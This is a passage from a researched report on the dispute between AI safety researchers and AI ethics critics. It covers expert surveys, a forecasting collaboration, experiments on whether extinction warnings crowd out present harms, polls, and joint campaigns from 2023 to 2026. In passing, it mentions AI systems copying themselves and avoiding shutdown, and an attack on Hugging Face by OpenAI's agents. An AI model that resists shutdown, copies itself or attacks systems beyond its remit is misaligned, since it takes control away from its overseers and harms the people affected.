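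The spread of the ratings is a better test of whether the experts were split. If half the experts had answered 1 and the other half 5, the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers lie from the average, would be 2. If they had used all five ratings equally often, it would be 1.41. For Field's nine statements it lies between 1.03 and 1.32, so the experts were not split between the extremes. They could still have formed two milder camps, around 2 and 4, since an even split between those two ratings would produce a standard deviation of 1.

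The safety researchers' averages do differ from the other groups', but they come from very few people. Field's percentages for each occupation fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, and a total of 86 would include eight safety researchers. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came through the fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

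At least a fifth of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks, since the shares agreeing with each statement add up to 120 per cent. These respondents may think that others exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with the safety literature rather than unconvinced by it. He found that 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. This is safety researchers' term for the reasoning about resources and shutdown that Häggström sets out. Less familiar respondents tended to worry less. But people who find the idea implausible also have less reason to read about it, so their scepticism could explain their unfamiliarity.

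His own experiment gives little support to the idea that sceptics are sceptical because they lack information. Each respondent read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of them. However, people can't learn a field in a few minutes of reading, and only 87 respondents reached the final part of the survey.

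Field's statements barely covered the critics' concerns, but some respondents raised them anyway. One wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another pointed to slow damage to society, such as rising inequality.

A much larger survey let people name their own worries. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer.

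Only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk, and 4.0 per cent mentioned alignment and control. The critics' main concerns were about as rare, with bias at 4.5 per cent, power concentration at 3.9 per cent and inequality at 3.8 per cent. Jobs came up more often, at 7.1 per cent. The two largest categories, malicious use (10.6 per cent) and misuse (9.9 per cent), don't clearly belong to either group. The team's earlier report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), says that researchers "do not speak with one voice".

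O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the safety field. One of them, Karanam, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by saying that the survey "suggests not". This goes too far, because respondents had to name their biggest worry. Somebody who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe might still name misinformation, which they see every day. By the same reasoning, the survey would show that researchers aren't concerned about power concentration, although most of them said the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities.

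When researchers are asked to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, their answers sound more alarming. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), roughly 40 per cent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent, according to Field. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain people are and leaves no room for other worries. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey left out two conferences on AI ethics, including FAccT. O'Donovan and colleagues' own newer survey may also miss many critics, because it recruited researchers through four technical categories of an online archive. Only about 5 per cent of those invited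 completed it.

Both surveys of opinion point to one real divide, over how far AI will go. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51 per cent of researchers thought AGI was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent), though few did, and less likely to name hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent). Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 33 per cent thought they were about equal and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater.

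Grouping people rather than opinions is a better way to find out whether they form blocs. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao, Calice and Brossard used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 40.9 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8 per cent were ambiguous, 20.6 per cent were positive, 9.5 per cent were sceptical and almost nobody was indifferent. Neither of the quarrelling camps seems to represent a large part of AI research, and most researchers could probably agree with some of what each side says.

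### Eight weeks of argument

The surveys mostly record opinions that nobody had tried to change. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues first reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

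Eleven participants were "concerned" and eleven were "sceptical". The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were specialists. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

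| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

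At the start, the concerned group's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe was 250 times the sceptics' estimate. By the end, it was still about 167 times the sceptics' estimate. The concerned group accounted for nearly all of the change in percentage points, and many participants didn't attribute the changes in their own estimates to the arguments they had heard.

The Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. But a commenter on the Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' description of the concerned position left out that group's first point, that humanity survives only if many things go right. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe requires a long chain of unlikely events will consider it improbable, while someone who thinks survival requires such a chain will expect catastrophe.

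The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet the Institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5 per cent, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

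Some answers could widen the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers found these abilities, and the concerned group's estimate rose from 20 to 25 per cent while the sceptics' rose from 0.12 to 1 per cent. The gap would grow from about 20 percentage points to 24, even though the sceptics' estimate had risen about eightfold. If testers found nothing for years, the concerned group would become less worried and the gap would shrink.

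The groups also wanted different evidence. The questions most informative to the concerned participants were mostly about alignment research, while those most informative to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects, a common subject of public debate, mattered little to either group's estimate. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. People on each side apparently relied on the judgement of others they trusted, even after weeks of studying the arguments.

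In their longer forecasts, both groups expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years differed by only ten percentage points. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents.

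People disagree about whether the lack of movement shows that the arguments are weak. Another commenter argued that if a long theoretical argument can't persuade people with a good record of prediction and little to lose by changing their minds, it probably isn't strong enough. A different commenter pointed out that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples. The superforecasters' record is some reason to trust them, but the Institute leaves open how much even accurate forecasts for 2030 should affect our trust in forecasts for 2100.

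The figure of 0.12 per cent is not good evidence of what careful forecasters believe today. The participants made their estimates more than three years ago, within months of GPT-4's release. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views more than theory would, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023.

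### Disagreement and distrust

The study's main limitation for understanding the quarrel between safety researchers and critics is that the Institute recruited mostly expert forecasters as sceptics, not people who criticise corporate power. The participants disagreed about a probability and did not have to decide whether the other side was working for the wrong people. A critic could accept the 20 per cent estimate and still refuse to let AI companies decide what to do about it. Some critics would also have distrusted the exercise because Open Philanthropy paid for it and its staff helped choose one of the groups.

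Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had more mixed results. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in one reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought that both theories had become more precise, or that they now knew when each one held. The scholars were describing themselves and their opponents, so they may have been too generous to both. But their answers suggest that a joint study can be useful even if nobody changes their mind.

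Research on contact between groups deals more directly with distrust. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies in "A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory" (2006) and found that people with more contact with another group tend to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was a modest −0.21 or so. Contact helped more when the groups had equal status, shared goals, cooperation and the support of authorities, but it tended to help even when not all of these were present. It also seemed to help when people had not chosen it, as with Fonda and Towne on the college board in Fulton County.

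This applies only in part to the dispute about AI. About half of the samples concerned racial or ethnic groups, and the studies measured how people felt about one another, not whether they came to agree. Safety researchers and critics are divided by opinions they chose, and their funding is unequal. Contact might convince a critic that a safety researcher at Anthropic is sincere, but the critic would still object to Anthropic's power, and should do so if the objection is sound.

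A closer test would recruit actual critics and safety researchers, give them a shared task, and ask each group before and afterwards how likely the other is to keep an agreement. In the coalition research, that expectation mattered as much as common goals, and it could improve even if nobody changed their estimate of extinction risk.

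## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

The distraction argument contains three claims to test separately, that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms, take up press and political attention, and draw money away. The evidence is fairly good on public concern but much weaker on attention and money.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run in February, May and June 2024. All participants were American except in May, when half were British.

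Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ only in content. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how significant it would be if it happened.

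The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing 69 preregistered hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
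| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

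The headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only the drop of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction argument. It narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual threshold of 0.05, and it didn't reappear in June. The June p-value before adjustment (0.45) implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so there was probably no drop as large as May's in June. The two results average to a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which chance could explain.

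The ratings of impact are also hard to interpret. Participants thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, but rated the two as about equally significant if they happened. Few people can believe that human extinction would matter no more than biased software, so many participants probably rated both highly. Hoes sums up the findings more cautiously than the article's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

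Even clear evidence that extinction warnings don't make people less concerned about present harms wouldn't settle whether they draw attention and money away from those harms. The published studies compare people who read extinction headlines with people who read none. But if a newspaper has room for one AI story and prints the one about extinction, its readers miss the story about a biased hiring program. Critics would lose attention even if no reader became less concerned about bias.

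Participants can also give both dangers a nine on a rating scale, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on loss of control can't spend the same afternoon on hiring software. By February 2024, the control group had already lived through a year of news about extinction. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a little more such news, which may differ from that of a long campaign.

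### Press attention

Extinction stories do not seem to have pushed present harms out of the news. If they had, existential risks should make up a large share of the coverage of AI's risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that they ranked fifth among six categories of risk reported by news outlets in 27 countries. Societal risks ranked first and environmental risks last. A closely related study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found that news coverage put more emphasis than academic papers on tangible harms such as misinformation, misuse, and social and economic damage.

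These studies can't show how much space present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. But coverage of harms was thin before the extinction debate began. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2018 study found that nearly 60 per cent of British news articles on AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. So five years before the open letter of March 2023, company publicity was already taking up space that critics might have wanted.

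Search data are a rough measure of public attention. Searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than in the months after ChatGPT's release. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation, while those for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by the same amount. Several prominent critics, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster than before.

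A simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, however, because interest in all AI topics was growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searches for algorithmic bias rose from 100 to 150 a day but would have risen to 160 without the extinction warnings. The warnings would then have reduced searches by 10 a day, even though the comparison shows an increase of 50.

A regression that allows for general interest in AI, run on Google data from January 2022 onwards, shows no clear effect of interest in existential risk on ten of 14 topics. The effects on the other four are clear but small. When interest in existential risk rose, interest in copyright and AI ethics fell, while interest in Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose. So the warnings may have brought some critics a larger audience while drawing a little attention away from two of their subjects. But the regression assumes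 that nothing else, such as a lawsuit or a new product, affected both interest in extinction and interest in the other topics, which is unlikely.

### Political attention

The best evidence that warnings of extinction crowd out present harms in politics is the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover all of democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing bias, misinformation and job losses. That division of work is reasonable, provided those processes receive as much effort.

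Lawmakers and governments still addressed present harms in their other work that year. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini praised its breadth. Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy, although introducing a bill takes far less of Congress's time than passing one. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

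At least one prominent sceptic has given up the argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's article and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it appeared. He thinks the warnings have distracted neither individual people nor the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since the executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

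The evidence falls well short of measuring whether extinction warnings draw political attention away from present harms. A good test would record how many hours legislative committees spent on present harms and on extinction risk before and after a burst of warnings, then compare the change with that in places where the warnings got little coverage.

### Money

Critics' organisations did not lose their main funders after the warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023, raising its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant to about $443,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, and Humanity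 AI pledged $500 million two years later.

Grants take months to arrange, so the foundations may have decided on the August 2023 grants before the warnings could affect them, but this can't explain the 2025 pledge. The foundations might still have given more without the extinction warnings, but critics haven't pointed to a donor who switched. The figures fit Häggström's idea of a growing pool better than a fixed one, although ChatGPT could have enlarged the pool without any help from safety researchers. The figures also cover only foundation grants, not what companies spend on their own ethics staff.

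### Which warnings move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that present harms move people more than the prospect of extinction does. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their two co-authors work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. All four take the danger of extinction seriously. They recommend campaigning on everyday worries to create demand for rules that would also reduce the largest risks.

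In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation polled about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI low among the world's problems, below war, climate change and unemployment. When asked about particular effects of AI, 60 per cent were worried about relationships and 57 per cent about jobs. But Trippenbach and colleagues also report that in various polls around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. About as many people seem to worry about loss of control as about jobs, so if jobs make a better campaign, it must be because people are more willing to act on that worry.

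To test this, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method produces a ranking because nobody can rate every message highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

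This result gives the critics little support. Inequality, one of their central themes, did worse than weapons of mass destruction, which safety researchers count among the catastrophic risks. The test didn't include discrimination as a theme. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), which collected the fears of 330 Americans in their own words, found a similar pattern. Respondents mentioned fewer jobs 144 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times, and bias 26 times. The public worries most about work, which some critics also stress, but its other priorities don't match either group's.

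Trippenbach and colleagues go too far in calling messages about existential risk ineffective. A ranking always puts some theme last, even if every message would persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the score for mental health. Without it, people would have picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. The respondents were also only predicting what might lead them to sign a petition or contact a representative, and nobody checked whether they did.

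A messaging firm's test suggests that campaigns may not need to settle the argument about extinction to win support for rules on AI. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included a required "kill switch" for use in a crisis and more control by citizens over data centres. Engagious has an interest in selling such advice, but a separate poll also found broad support for rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 86 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

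### Whether the two kinds of worry rise together

The same Quinnipiac poll found that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar result from a poll of 2,051 adults two weeks earlier. Most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others.

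CBS News also found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about its other effects. If people had a fixed amount of worry, those who worried more about jobs would worry less about everything else. Clearer Thinking asked one group of people about 16 concerns over AI, and only the possible suffering of AI systems scored clearly below the rest. Some of this pattern may arise because people who tick "very concerned" once simply keep ticking it. The pattern also doesn't show that one worry causes another. Distrust of AI companies could contribute to both, and 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

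Worries about extinction and about present harms have mostly grown together. YouGov (2025) found that between March and June 2025, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37 to 43 per cent, while the share very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent. Worry about jobs has grown more recently. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and Gallup (2026) found a rise from 73 to 79 per cent in a single year.

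Concern fell on one measure, however. In August 2024, 48 per cent of American workers told YouGov that AI would reduce jobs in their own industry, but only 31 per cent said so in June 2025. The share who feared for their own job or hours stayed at about 35 per cent, so if news about extinction was distracting people from job losses, it wasn't making them less worried about their own work.

September 2026 offers a rougher test, because warnings of extinction suddenly filled the news. In one poll at the end of the month, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Neither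 poll shows people losing interest in AI's present effects while they heard about extinction.

The share of people who say they fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9 to 16 per cent included AI or robots, while 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war. People can be concerned about a catastrophe because it would be terrible, even if they think it very unlikely, so the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll can't be read as the share of Americans who expect AI to threaten humanity.

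This fear has also grown among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 per cent of liberals are now concerned about it, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the figure for conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Engagious found that warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Liberals are presumably also the most likely audience for technology critics, so the people who have become more afraid of extinction are probably not the hardest for critics to reach.

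## Joint statements and campaigns, 2023 to 2026

Many people worry about both extinction and present harms, but organisations that campaign on one have rarely managed to work with organisations that campaign on the other. Their record of working together from 2023 to 2026 consists mainly of six campaigns. The Future of Life Institute, a well-funded nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised three of them and the main event of a fourth. A critic who distrusts the institute has the same reason to stay away from all four, so the six campaigns are not independent tests of whether the groups can cooperate.

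### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the quarrel famous. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 31,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

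The organisers cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), the paper over which Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google, as evidence that AI posed profound risks. Gebru and her co-authors, including Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. In a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, they supported watermarks, which they had already proposed, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points.

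They also accused the organisers of ignoring every harm AI was already causing, including worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. This was only partly fair. The organisers did ask whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, but they wrote nothing about the people whose labour and data go into the models.

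The organisers made the disagreement worse with a footnote that listed eugenics, along with human cloning, among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. They evidently meant it as an example of successful restraint, but the critics replied that eugenics was a real and harmful practice that had never stopped.

The two sides wanted more similar policies than this exchange suggests. Both wanted people to be able to recognise synthetic media and companies to answer for the harm their systems cause. The critics also wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and wanted the people most affected, such as migrants, gig workers and artists, to have a say. A pause would not have prevented any of this. The critics mainly objected to endorsing the institute's account of the danger, or the institute itself, which they called longtermist. The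 Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters.

Many of the people who signed did not fully accept the institute's account either. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, nearly all of them early signatories, and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Respondents signed because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Their worries included job losses, concentrated power and environmental damage, which critics share.

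The 37 people who replied may not be typical, and the paper was not peer-reviewed. But the Future of Life Institute (2023) also acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter. So the letter brought together people with different reasons for wanting more caution, though not the best-known critics.

No leading laboratory paused. One signatory, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter gave companies cover to be cautious and had probably slowed them down, but he admitted that nobody could know. The letter clearly attracted attention, which many signatories had wanted.

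The groups then mostly organised separately. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to TIME, the center wanted to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Critics issued their own statement, which the AI Now Institute reproduces in *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. Its signatories, including Alondra Nelson, the Algorithmic Justice League and Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that treating a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on risk would concentrate power further.

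One joint effort did follow within seven months, when the youth organisation Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wrote to leading members of Congress in October 2023. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), called for a federal licensing system with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would test for bias and discrimination as well as for loss of control and help with building weapons. A developer would have to show that an advanced system was fair and safe before releasing it.

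This is a much better model of cooperation than the pause letter, because a single licence would serve both groups' purposes. But Congress didn't adopt it, and the two organisations had less to overcome than the institute and Gebru would have had, because Encode Justice already took loss of control seriously.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three organisations sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against economic inequality and concentrated corporate power. The bill is probably the closest the two groups have come to writing a law together, because its sponsors included both a safety organisation and a critic of corporate power.

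Under the California bill, companies that spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general would have been able to sue a company whose model caused a catastrophe. The bill also provided for a public computing centre, which would have addressed concentrated power by giving researchers outside the large companies access to expensive hardware. But most of the bill dealt with catastrophes such as attacks on infrastructure, and it contained little about hiring software or face recognition, which concern AI ethics scholars.

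The bill still attracted many supporters from outside the safety field. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, reproduces the sponsors' list of supporters, which includes the Service Employees International Union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, food and iron workers, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation. More than 120 employees of leading AI companies also supported the bill. The list names only two of over 70 academic supporters, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, so it is unclear whether any of the others were AI ethics scholars.

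SAG-AFTRA's members had direct experience of present harms. In 2023 they went on strike, partly over AI, and won a rule requiring studios to get performers' consent before making digital copies of them. *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) reports that the union cited its members' experience of AI in its letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. But SB 1047 would have done little about digital copies, and Newsom had just signed two other bills on that subject. More than 125 entertainment figures, including Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes, signed a separate letter, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). The Verge quoted them as saying the bill was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone".

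Most of the AI industry opposed SB 1047, as did the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Eight industry and policy groups, including NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, signed the letter in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). One of the eight, the R Street Institute, also published another coalition's appeal, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), whose signatories thought the bill's basic flaw was that it regulated model development.

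Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it burdened companies, covered only the largest models, and took no account of whether people used a system in a high-risk setting. Many critics also want rules that focus on how people use AI, but the veto didn't give them any, so neither group gained from it.

The alliance continued after the defeat, and a year later a coalition wrote in support of SB 53, a narrower bill that built on the work of a panel Newsom had set up. In the letter, which Encode (2025) published under its shortened name, the signatories described their years of work on social media's harm to young people. They argued that politicians had failed to act in time and that some of the same companies were now leading the AI race. Newsom signed SB 53 that month. The law requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but omits SB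 1047's broader liability provisions.

The argument from social media's history is useful for a coalition because people can accept it without sharing a forecast about superintelligence. It relies on the same industry's past conduct, which critics have studied for years. But the groups that made the argument mostly worked on children and social media, so their support is little evidence of how scholars such as Gebru would respond.

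### The fight over state laws in 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill threatened legislation that each group supported. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by automated systems, and California's legislators were considering SB 53.

Unions, child-safety groups, AI safety organisations, populists and state officials from both parties all fought the ban, though no single organisation convened them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill.

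The victory was less secure than the margin suggests. Two days earlier, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed on a five-year version of the ban with Ted Cruz, its main advocate. She then withdrew her support, the compromise collapsed, and Cruz voted to remove the ban. Many Republican state officials also objected to losing power to Washington, whatever they thought about AI. The 99 votes therefore don't measure how many senators the coalition had persuaded.

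The alliance had reason to continue because the threat soon returned. In November Donald Trump demanded a single federal standard (Colorado Politics, *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity*, 2025). He complained that some states were trying to build diversity policies into AI models and produce "Woke AI". Progressives such as Senator Bernie Sanders argued that states had to be free to set their own limits (Bowden, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*). In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

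Trump's complaint suggests that the critics had more to lose from a compromise than the safety organisations did, because an administration that objects to rules on discrimination might accept some rules on catastrophes in exchange for abolishing the discrimination rules. Whatever their reasons, the safety organisations that later rejected such a trade in the draft federal bill did not abandon the critics.

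### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's next large petition was far shorter. Its signatories wanted governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The institute has counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter. The best-known signatories included Bengio, Hinton, the businessman Richard Branson, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the populist strategist Steve Bannon.

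These names show that the institute could attract support from the populist right and from former government officials, but they are little evidence of cooperation with technology critics. Some critics could not easily have signed. Bender rejects the term "artificial intelligence", so a ban on superintelligence would seem to her to take the companies' claims too seriously. Émile Torres would presumably object to lifting the ban once scientists called superintelligence safe.

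Requiring public support was still a step towards the critics, who had long argued that people should have a say in the technology they will live with. The pause letter included nothing as definite. The one-sentence statement leaves the practical questions unanswered, including how a regulator would recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it. Mitchell had raised a similar problem in 2023, when she said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

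No government imposed the ban, but the demand was repeated almost word for word in the institute's next project.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026

In early January 2026 about 90 people met in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organisers. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invited the participants she interviewed. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't attend but helped write the text.

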